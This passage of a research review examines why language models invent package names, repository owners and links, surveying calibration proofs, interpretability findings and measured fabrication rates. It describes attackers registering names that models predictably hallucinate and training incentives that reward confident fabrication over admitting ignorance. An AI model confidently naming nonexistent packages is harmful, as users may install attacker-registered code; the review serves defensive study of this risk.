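These cases show that the names are predictable, but not that the attackers got them from a language model. The phishing site's creator used an AI coding assistant, but Unit 42 describes the assistant copying shop pages and writing server code, not suggesting the domain. In another case, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced the same name. A person can create a convincing address by combining a brand with an obvious word, much as a model does.

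The cases also don't show that persistence makes registration more likely. Unit 42 describes only six of them and does not compare persistent domains with the rest. For packages, Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months. The rate was about 1% both for names that all five models had invented (1 of 104) and for the others (24 of 2,178). With so few registrations, only a large difference would have been detectable.

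### Agreement is not evidence that a name exists

A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust answers that change. This catches invented answers that the model sampled by chance, but misses those it is most likely to give, because it tends to repeat them.

Suppose a model names 100 packages, 20 of them invented. Assume that 90% of the real names return in all ten reruns, and that 43% of the invented ones do, as in the test by Spracklen and colleagues. Then 72 real names and about 9 invented ones return every time, so 11% of the names that always return are invented. Among the names that fail to return at least once, 59% are invented. Rerunning the prompt is therefore a useful way to flag suspect names, but it gives limited reassurance about the names that always return.

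At low temperature even that reassurance disappears. Under greedy decoding all 100 names return every time, and 20% of them are still invented.

Disagreement between repeated samples was little better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones among the confident answers that Huang and colleagues studied. With ten samples at T = 0.7, it scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Raising the temperature to 1 added only about 0.01. The entropy of the token probabilities scored higher, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the probabilities contained some information about errors that the repeated answers did not.

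Liu found the same pattern on questions where all ten answers fell into one group. Disagreement was zero for every one of these questions, so it necessarily scored exactly 0.5, while token entropy scored 0.603.

Repetition is better evidence that an answer is real when a model gives real answers consistently and varies its invented ones, as in Naser's citation study. Even in that study, about one in nine of the repeated references did not exist.

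Comparing different models catches more inventions, but it has the same weakness. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model. The names that models share can still account for many of the inventions users receive. In Churilov's data, the 104 names common to all five models were under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names.

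Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials and documentation, which refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules. Models that learned the same mistake can then produce the same unregistered name. More than half of the 104 names are one edit away from the name of a registered package.

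## Why do unfamiliar prompts lead models to invent names?

Models learn how names are formed more thoroughly than they learn which names exist. Every package name in the training data is an example of how such names are formed, but a model can learn that a particular package exists only from texts about it. If the model has no stored name for the subject of a prompt, it can still combine familiar parts into a convincing name.

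Python package names often begin with `py` or `python-` and end in `-client`, `-sdk` or `-api`. Code repository addresses have the form `owner/repository`, and documentation often sits under a path such as `/docs/api`.

### Building a name from parts

Suppose a user asks for a Python package that reads data from flow meters made by Tarnwell, a fictional company that the training data hardly mention. For a common task, such as working with tables, the model has seen one name (pandas) so often that this name gets most of the probability. For Tarnwell it has only the company's name from the prompt and the usual patterns:

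| Beginning | Probability | Ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | `-client` | 40% |
| `py` | 25% | none | 25% |
| `python-` | 15% | `-sdk` | 20% |
| | | `-api` | 15% |

These parts combine into 12 names. If the ending doesn't depend on the beginning, the most likely name is `tarnwell-client`, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If the company's real package is `python-tarnwell-sdk`, the model names it in 3% of its answers (0.15 × 0.2) and invents a package in the other 97%. Greedy decoding would produce `tarnwell-client` every time. If the company had happened to choose that name, the answer would be correct even though the name wasn't in the model's training data.

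In the same way, the model could compose a repository called `tarnwell/tarnwell-python` or a help page at `docs.tarnwell.example/api`.

This account is an inference from the names that models produce. It fits Unit 42's addresses, where a question about billing led to an invented `billing` subdomain. It also fits the answers that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a different machine-learning title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave another and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three answers sounded like dissertation titles and suited Kalai's field.

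If models compose names when they have none stored, they should behave similarly whether the subject is very rare or does not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on made-up concepts, reports that they do.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can invent a name by composition, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) offers a statistical reason why training leaves it inclined to do so. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

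A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the claims a model generates. Take all the claims that the model makes with probability z. If the model is calibrated, these claims appear in real text with an average probability of z:

average of p(y) over claims y with g(y) = z equals z

Here g(y) is the model's probability of generating the claim and p(y) is the claim's probability in real text. The definition applies to claims, not tokens, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write gibberish. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates as likely, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss.

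The proof also needs an estimate of how many facts the training data lack. Suppose the data consist of a million documents with one fact each, and 200,000 of these facts appear in only one document. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical statistical result, implies that about 20% of new documents will contain a fact missing from the training data. Facts seen once indicate how much remains unseen, because if nearly every fact in a large sample has turned up several times, few new ones are left.

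A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to claims that don't appear in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false claims.

A more cautious model could give unseen claims a total probability of only 5%. It would then give 95% to facts it has seen, which make up only 80% of new documents, so it would be miscalibrated by 15 percentage points.

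With a probability of at least 99%, the full bound is

share of false claims ≥ F₁/n − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where F₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once and n is the number of training documents. In the example, F₁/n is 20% and 7/√n is 0.7%. Assume a miscalibration of 2 points, and a million true facts against a trillion plausible falsehoods, which makes the third term 0.03%. At least 17.3% of the model's claims are then false. For the cautious model, the bound drops to 4.3%.

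Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound is about as high as it can be. They describe a simple calibrated model. In this example, it would state a random known fact 80% of the time and a random unseen claim 20% of the time, so at most 20% of its claims would be false.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that every fact in the training data is true, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change. It also assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts and that, after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true, although a weaker version of the bound allows limited differences. The model is assumed to generate text without a prompt.

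### Do packages and publications fit the proof?

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their bound explains invented citations. Except for very recent papers, publications usually appear in the training data more than once, since even an uncited paper is often listed on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. For these older publications, the share of facts seen only once is therefore low, and the bound doesn't require the model to invent anything. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, because a model has to store so much other information in its parameters that it may not retain every title.

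The same reasoning probably applies to popular packages, whose names appear in many programs and tutorials. The bound matters more for an obscure package or a web page that only one site links to. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which can leave a fact appearing only once.

The proof also fits packages and links poorly because their names follow patterns. Some unseen names are therefore more likely to exist than others, and `tarnwell-client` is a much better guess than a random string. A model that has learned the patterns will sometimes guess correctly, so it could invent fewer names than the bound implies. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumption may fail for facts that are partly systematic.

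The bound also assumes a degree of calibration that the assistants people use may lack. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Greater miscalibration lowers the bound's minimum rate of false claims, but not the actual rate. A model can become miscalibrated by declining to answer or by becoming overconfident, and the assistants that Huang and colleagues tested were more often confidently wrong than their base models.

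Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all language models, as some writers have concluded. A system would never state a falsehood if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else. But pretraining optimises a model to match how people write, and this system would do that poorly.

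A language model can predict text well and still rarely produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Fewer than 1% of its outputs contain a falsehood, yet its prediction loss is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is a small increase for a long document. Their proof therefore relies on calibration rather than prediction loss.

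### Adding a prompt

The original proof doesn't involve prompts, so it can't give a hallucination rate for unfamiliar ones. In an appendix, Kalai and Vempala write that out-of-distribution prompts "can lead to significantly more hallucinations". Their example is a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. If every user sent a model the worst possible prompt, the model's rate of false statements would be very high. By contrast, a model doesn't have to supply facts that the prompt already contains.

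The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the proof to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". It compares writing a correct answer with the seemingly easier task of recognising one. Take a test set in which half of the answers are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, accepting every answer above a certain threshold. Then

error rate of the model's answers ≥ 2 × share of answers sorted wrongly − correction terms

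If using the model's probabilities to classify test answers as correct or incorrect gets 15% of them wrong, at least about 30% of the answers the model writes are errors. So a model can't reliably avoid invented package names if its probabilities don't distinguish them from real ones.

When prompts are included, the argument about facts seen once applies to questions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound has correction terms that are small only for large data sets. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, lowers the bound by 11.8 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million.

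This version still assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues say that error rates may be even higher when users ask other kinds, and they list out-of-distribution prompts as a separate cause of errors. They do not calculate how much such prompts raise the error rate.

### Tests that reward guessing

A base model rarely generates "I don't know" because writers rarely stop partway through a document to say they don't know something. Post-training could teach it to do so, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

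Suppose a model has a 24% chance of being right if it names `tarnwell-client`. Its expected score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer:

| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.52 | 0 |
| −9 | −6.60 | 0 |

A penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to established tests and stating the threshold in the instructions.

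"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale suggests that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer with some false content. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes a set of tests. A fix that depends on an invented package would normally fail, but it would score no worse than submitting nothing.

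Human ratings may add to the incentive to fabricate. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare answers for training often prefer confident ones, so training rewards models more for a plausible fabrication than for admitting ignorance.

Both arguments are about what training and testing reward, and neither measures how many invented packages or links result. Developers can also train models to decline more often. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, answered only about half of the requests in the biomedical citation test described earlier.

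### Repetition, degenerate text and invention

A model that lacks the knowledge it needs can also start repeating itself. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition, degenerate text (a pattern repeated with small changes) and invention as three "fallback behaviours" under uncertainty. They tested Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Dolly, all open models that are now out of date.

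In the main test by Ivgi and colleagues, models completed lists for 95 trivia questions. Each prompt was for a list of 25 items, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, but no question had more than 15 correct answers. The models therefore had to stop early, repeat themselves or invent answers. The researchers also used biographies of people at five levels of fame, 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia, and a version of those questions about made-up names. They used greedy decoding for most of the experiments.

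Within a list, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repetitions. The other models and data sets showed the same order. Larger models, models trained for longer and most instruction-tuned models repeated less and invented more.

The questions about made-up names had no correct answers. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15% of the list with inventions, while larger ones filled over 30%. None of them declined to answer. Unfamiliar prompts caused problems for both smaller and larger models, but the larger ones were more likely to give answers a reader might believe.

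Asking models to be cautious didn't reliably help. When Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more than before.

Ivgi and colleagues had Pythia-12B generate five lists per question at each of several temperatures. At higher temperatures, the lists contained fewer repetitions, more inventions and fewer correct facts. Other models showed the same trend, as did top-p sampling. The loss of correct facts is expected when the correct fact is the most likely continuation, since greedy decoding always picks it and sampling sometimes picks something else.

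Some of the increase in inventions may come from the counting method, as with Unit 42's unique addresses. Every later appearance of a fact counted as a repetition, so a list that repeated one false name ten times had one invention, while a list of ten different false names had ten.

Ivgi and colleagues left code to future research and did not measure invented links. They mention web addresses only in an example of degenerate text, a list of addresses that differ in their last letter. Still, their trivia lists resemble the package lists requested in the studies by Spracklen and colleagues and by Djire and colleagues. A model asked for more packages than it knows could likewise give real names first and invented ones later.

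### How models recognise familiar names

Invention would be less of a problem if models could detect when they lack information and decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small Google models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B have internal signals that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. Across all four subjects, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one of the "unknown" directions was active for "Michael Joordan", and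 its "known" counterpart for "Michael Jordan".

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names:

| Change to the model | Effect on its answers |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" direction | It declined almost every question |
| Strengthen the "known" direction | It declined slightly less often |
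| Remove the "unknown" direction | It declined much less often |

The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but strengthening the "known" direction made it invent an answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline a question about a famous player. The changes were around twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

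The directions also changed how the models retrieved facts. Certain components, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" direction made them attend less even to known ones. If little information about the name reaches the answer, the model may have to rely on the usual form of such answers. That would fit how package names are composed, although Ferrando and colleagues did not test packages or links.

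A related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, may explain why models sometimes invent an answer instead of declining. Internal features that lead the model to say it can't answer appear to be active by default in conversations with a user. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features made it name a seemingly random sport.

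This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. When asked about a lesser-known researcher, it declined without intervention.

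In the Karpathy example, the model named a real paper that he did not write, but the same failure could produce an invented title. The example suggests that a partly familiar subject may be riskier than a completely unknown one, because the model recognises the name and starts to answer. The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, and the explanation of the mechanism is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

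Recognising unfamiliar names may also help less with packages than with people. A question about Wilson Brown contains the unfamiliar name, so the model can react to it before answering. A request for a package that fills gaps in river-level data contains only ordinary words, and the unfamiliar name, perhaps `rivergauge_tools`, doesn't appear until the model writes it.

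## How much does the rate rise on unfamiliar prompts?

Unfamiliar prompts raised the rate of wrong or invented names in almost every experiment, but the increase ranged from perhaps a couple of percentage points to more than ninety. It was small when the model was free to name something it knew, and largest when only one name was correct and the model had probably never learned it. Prompts that contain a false name also produce high rates, but partly because models tend to accept what the user tells them.

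### Repositories newer than the training data

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the largest effect of recency. They asked six models for a command that downloads a code repository from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The prompt gave only the repository's name, so the model had to supply the account that owns it. The owner of `You-Dont-Know-JS`, for example, is `getify`, which nobody could guess from the name.

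Five of the repositories dated from 2013 to 2018 and ten from 2025. Each model answered 100 times per repository, for a total of 9,000 answers. The table gives the share of answers with the wrong owner:

| Model | Repositories from 2013–2018 | Repositories from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 96.5% |
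| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 72.3% |
| Average | 0.9% | 92.4% |

All six models have since had successors, which have presumably learned about some of these repositories and would fail on newer ones instead.

Some wrong answers pointed to a real repository that belongs to someone else, so 92.4% is an upper limit on the share of invented repositories.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to when each model's training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5's results fit this explanation. It always named the right owner for the two oldest of the ten recent repositories, from January and February 2025, and never did for seven of the other eight. The eighth, `VoxCPM`, dates from the second half of 2025, yet Opus named its owner, OpenBMB, 77% of the time. Opus may have inferred the owner because OpenBMB had already published models with similar names, such as MiniCPM.

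The comparison also doesn't separate age from popularity. The old repositories had between 184,000 and 343,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. Testing old but obscure repositories would have shown how much of the gap comes from recency alone. And because the test covered only 15 repositories, the 9,000 answers are much weaker evidence than they seem. Still, a gap of more than 90 points is too large to be due to chance in which repositories were selected.

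In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent repository, the right owner never appeared in 100 answers. Lowering the temperature could hardly help in those cases, since it can only favour answers that the model already gives some probability. The wrong answers also varied widely. On average, a model gave 29.7 different answers about each recent repository and 1.4 about each old one.

### Recent topics with a free choice of package

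Spracklen and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they compared programming topics from 2023 with earlier ones. They used Stack Overflow questions from each period and tasks based on each period's most downloaded packages. All 16 models invented more Python packages on the recent topics, by 10% on average. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the summary and figure both show the higher rate for recent topics.

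The paper doesn't specify whether the 10% increase is relative or in percentage points. The average Python rate was 15.8%, so a relative increase would mean roughly 15.0% on older topics and 16.6% on recent ones. An increase of 10 points would mean about 10.8% and 20.8%.

It is clearer that the rate rises than by how much. If recency made no difference, the chance that all 16 models would do worse on recent topics would be 1 in 65,536. The true chance is higher because several of the models are closely related and all answered the same prompts.

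The effect is smaller partly because some of the questions from 2023 were familiar to the models. A more important reason is probably that programming tasks rarely have only one solution. A model that has to fetch data from a new online service can use `requests`, a Python package that is more than ten years old, but a model asked who owns a repository has no such alternative.

### Less common programming languages

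Comparing programming languages is one way to test the effect of rarity. If scarce training data makes models invent packages more often, they should invent more in Rust than in Python or JavaScript, which have far more public code.

Djire and colleagues found that all eight models they tested invented a larger share of packages in Ruby and in Rust than in Python. The average share per prompt was also higher for Rust (29.9%) than for Python (16.7%), so the gap isn't just a result of long lists.

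Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested 11 models on coding tasks in three languages, five times per prompt. They counted the share of prompts whose answer imported at least one nonexistent package. The rates under ordinary prompts compare as follows:

| Study | JavaScript | Python | Ruby | Rust | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djire and colleagues | 23.4% | 22.2% | 35.1% | 38.2% | Share of packages named |
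| Krishna and colleagues | 14.7% | 23.1% | not tested | 24.7% | Share of prompts with an invention |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 21.3% | 15.8% | not tested | not tested | Share of packages named |

Rust has the highest rate in both studies that include it. But Krishna and colleagues found a nearly equal rate for Python, which is one of the most popular languages, while Rust ranks only 14th in the two popularity surveys they cite. So scarce training data can't be the whole explanation. Their rate for Python may be too high, though, because they looked for imported packages, and names in Python import lines often differ from those in the registry.

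The size of the registry may also matter. In January 2025, npm listed about 3.4 million JavaScript packages, PyPI 605,000 and crates.io 170,000. An invented name is therefore more likely to match a real package by chance in JavaScript than in Rust.

Data from Spracklen and colleagues allow an estimate of this effect. Of the 76,489 invented Python package names their models produced, 8.7% matched real packages on npm and 0.2% matched real packages on crates.io. If those shares held for other languages, about one invented JavaScript name in eleven would go uncounted because it matched a real npm package. The same reduction would lower Rust's rate from 24.7% to about 22.6%, still far above JavaScript's 14.7%. The estimate is rough, since names invented for JavaScript would probably match npm packages more often than names invented for Python do. Even so, registry size seems to account for only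 part of the gap.

The choice of model also matters. The published rates of Krishna and colleagues, averaged separately for smaller and larger models, show almost no language gap among the larger ones:

| Models | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 7 to 15 billion parameters | 16.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |
| Four with 70 billion or more | 11.7% | 9.2% | 11.2% |

This suggests that the penalty for a rare language may shrink as models grow. But three of the four larger models are versions of Llama 3.1 70B and the fourth is GPT-4o, so the second row mostly describes one model family.

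### Go packages, whose names are web addresses

In Google's programming language Go, a package's name is its web address, often on GitHub, rather than a short name like `pandas`. A model therefore has to get both the owner and the repository right. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, asked five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen for commands that install Go packages and measured the share of named packages that didn't exist.

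On Go tasks adapted from 5,435 Stack Overflow questions, the rate was 40.6% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 34.0% for the one with 7 billion. Haque and colleagues tested no other language, so their results do not establish that Go is harder than Python.

They also used 974 basic programming exercises, originally written for Python. The smallest model's rate was higher on these, at 53.6%. Many such exercises probably need no package, so asking for an install command may have led the model to invent one.

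Haque and colleagues tested whether a package existed by checking whether its address responded. They acknowledge that some packages can be downloaded even though their address doesn't respond, so the check may have counted some real packages as invented.

### Requests for things that do not exist

The most unfamiliar subject is one that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests, in six languages, that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for a fictional package, header file or protocol. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The rest included misspelled package names and altered versions of familiar problems.

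Seventeen open-weight models each answered the requests once, at temperature 0 with one exception. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each answer treated the impossible thing as real. Its verdicts matched human labels for 94% of 138 sampled answers.

Across all the requests, 54% of the answers contained fabricated content and 31% were refusals. The other 15% solved the problem legitimately, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Of the answers with fabricated content, 19% first warned that the requested item might not exist or that the task might be impossible, while 66% gave complete code without warning.

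One prompt asked how to load settings with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist. Of the 17 models, 16 answered as if the package were real. DeepSeek V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

The rate of fabricated answers depended heavily on what the prompt asked for:

| Fictional item in the request | All 17 models | Five models with 80 billion parameters or more |
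|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI package | 63% | 50% |
| Java library | 33% | 15% |

By comparison, models fabricated an answer to only 14% of requests with a misspelled real package. Dasu and colleagues conclude that a correctly spelled fictional package is about seven times as likely as a misspelled real one to get a fabricated answer. That figure is for fictional npm packages, the worst category. For fictional PyPI packages, the ratio is 4.5.

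A misspelling is an easier test than a fictional name because the model can pass without detecting that the misspelled name is unregistered. The correct name is so familiar that the model tends to write it anyway, and the judge counted a silent correction as a correct answer. If a fictional name doesn't resemble a well-known one, the model has nothing to correct it to.

JavaScript has the highest rate even though models are trained on a great deal of it, so the order of the registries does not follow the popularity of the languages. Perhaps npm contains so many small packages with compound names that a new one seems plausible. The made-up names may also have been more convincing in some languages than in others, and the npm category had only 12 requests.

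### The same number of false packages in four languages

The prompts that Djire and colleagues seeded with false names provide a larger sample. They took nonexistent packages that other language models had named during coding tasks and told their eight models to install and use them, 1,000 times per language. On average, the share of packages that did not exist was 43.5 points higher than on ordinary prompts. The increase ranged from 20.6 points for Qwen 1.5B, which already had the highest rate on ordinary prompts, to 58.1 points for Gemma 4B. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 45 points, which its own tables contradict.)

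Rust, the worst language on ordinary prompts, had the lowest rate on these. Djire and colleagues suggest that Rust's strict naming rules limit fabrication. Their counts point to a simpler explanation:

| Language | Rate, ordinary prompts | Rate, prompts with false names | Nonexistent packages named | Real packages named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 73.3% | 8,845 | 3,426 |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 76.2% | 8,116 | 2,549 |
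| Ruby | 35.1% | 86.3% | 8,962 | 1,487 |
| Rust | 38.2% | 57.1% | 8,750 | 7,657 |

The rates are averages over the eight models, and the last two columns give totals for the prompts with false names. The models named almost as many nonexistent packages in Rust as in Ruby, but Rust's rate is almost 30 points lower because its answers also named five times as many real packages. A user who asked for a false Rust package was therefore no safer than one who asked for a false Ruby package.

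Djire and colleagues checked the false names only against npm and PyPI before reusing them for Ruby and Rust. A few may have belonged to real Ruby or Rust packages, but the overlap that Spracklen and colleagues found suggests this would be rare.

Krishna and colleagues likewise found that models named nonexistent packages almost twice as often when the prompt explicitly asked for one. The researchers made far fewer attempts with such prompts than with ordinary ones, so the factor of two is rough.

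### What a larger model buys

On ordinary prompts, larger models usually invent fewer packages. Krishna and colleagues found a clear correlation (p = 0.00028), and in each of the three model families that Djire and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger model's rate was much lower. On prompts with false names, most of that advantage disappeared:

| Smaller and larger model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with false names |
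|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B and 6.7B | 38.9% and 23.0% | 82.4% and 74.8% |
| Gemma 1B and 4B | 37.9% and 18.4% | 75.6% and 76.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B and 3B | 46.9% and 26.3% | 67.5% and 72.5% |

A larger model has probably memorised more real package names, which helps when the prompt leaves the choice of package open but doesn't by itself enable the model to reject a false name in the prompt.

The results of Dasu and colleagues, which include much larger models, point the same way. They sorted the models into three groups by size and compared the rates of fabricated answers:

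| Size of model | Mathematically or logically impossible tasks | Plausible but fictional software | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters or fewer | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks. For fictional software, the correlation with size was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.059). DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model, fabricated answers to all 22 requests for a fictional npm package or Rust crate.

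The improvement in the largest group comes mostly from one model, MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters. It fabricated answers to 31% of the requests for fictional software and 50% of those for npm packages and crates. The other four large models average about 69% and 94%, close to the middle group's 71% and 90%.

The larger and smaller models also differed in ways other than size. The smallest date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest from 2025 and 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran every model of up to 32 billion parameters with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, and ran the larger ones at full precision. Quantisation can change the rate greatly in either direction. In the Go study, it raised the smallest model's rate on basic exercises from 53.6% to 98.8%, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on Stack Overflow questions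 from 34.0% to 10.2%.

The fairest comparison of model sizes is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, two OpenAI models with the same training recipe. Their rates on fictional software were 79% and 80%, so having six times as many parameters made almost no difference.

Even on ordinary prompts, a model's size doesn't reliably predict its rate. Of the open-source models that Spracklen and colleagues tested, the smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest rate (13.6%). Krishna and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B in Python (25.9% against 5.5%) and JavaScript (24.4% against 11.4%). Nemotron, which Nvidia built on Llama 3.1 70B, had a JavaScript rate of 0.2%. Post-training evidently matters at least as much as size in that case, although Nemotron may also have used fewer packages, which would lower a rate counted per prompt. Zheng and colleagues found no effect of size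 in their Rust study, perhaps because they counted ordinary code as inventions.

### Unfamiliar subjects, false premises and hard tasks

A request for `dotenv-vault-lite` is unfamiliar, but it also rests on the false premise that the package exists. To see how much such premises matter, Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable requests. Each was an impossible request with a small edit, such as replacing a fictional Rust crate with a real one.

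Fabricated content appeared in 5% of the answers to the solvable requests and 54% of the answers to the impossible ones. The programming tasks were nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from what the prompt asked the model to use or achieve.

Wording also seems to matter. Answers contained fabrications 64% of the time when the request was phrased as routine work for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when the user claimed to be learning the language (95% interval for the difference: 8 to 34 points). Dasu and colleagues gave each request only one phrasing, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, but the phrasings ranked in the same order after they adjusted for the type of request. A phrase such as "for our internal docs" gives no information about whether a package exists, so if it changes the answer, something other than missing knowledge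 must be involved.

All 15 repositories in the test by Spira and colleagues exist, so its prompts contain no false premise. This makes the test better evidence that missing knowledge alone can cause very high error rates. Prompts with false names measure missing knowledge and compliance together, so their error rates are a poor estimate of how often models make errors when a user asks an honest question about an obscure subject.

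The results give little reason to think that difficulty by itself makes a model invent names, though a hard task can make it write faulty code. The largest models fabricated answers to mathematically impossible tasks only about half as often as to requests for fictional software. Familiar problems with a twist, which require some thought, had a rate of just 5%. The smallest Go model did worse on basic exercises than on real questions from programmers.

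### Models that decline

Some models declined more often than they fabricated. These are the outcomes for a selection of the models tested by Dasu and colleagues, across all 270 impossible requests:

| Model | Refused | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 428B | 60% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 60% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 671B | 31% | 53% |
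| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 14% | 68% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3% | 90% |

Reasoning before answering does not guarantee a refusal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B reasons first, but it refused far less often than Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that does not reason first.

MiniMax-M3's long reasoning also used up its limit of 16,384 tokens before it gave an answer on 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 solvable ones. When Dasu and colleagues repeated those 28 requests with a limit eight times as high, the model still failed to finish five of them. They counted the unfinished answers as fabrications, which added about five points to its rate.

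Given the 1,000 JavaScript prompts with false names, DeepSeek 1.3B named 379 packages and Gemma 4B named 1,909. Similar shares of these packages did not exist (84.4% and 88.6%), but Gemma 4B named about five times as many nonexistent packages. DeepSeek 1.3B apparently named no package in many of its answers. Djire and colleagues describe the DeepSeek models' output as suppressed and found their suggestions of little use in most settings, so these empty answers were probably failures rather than informed refusals.

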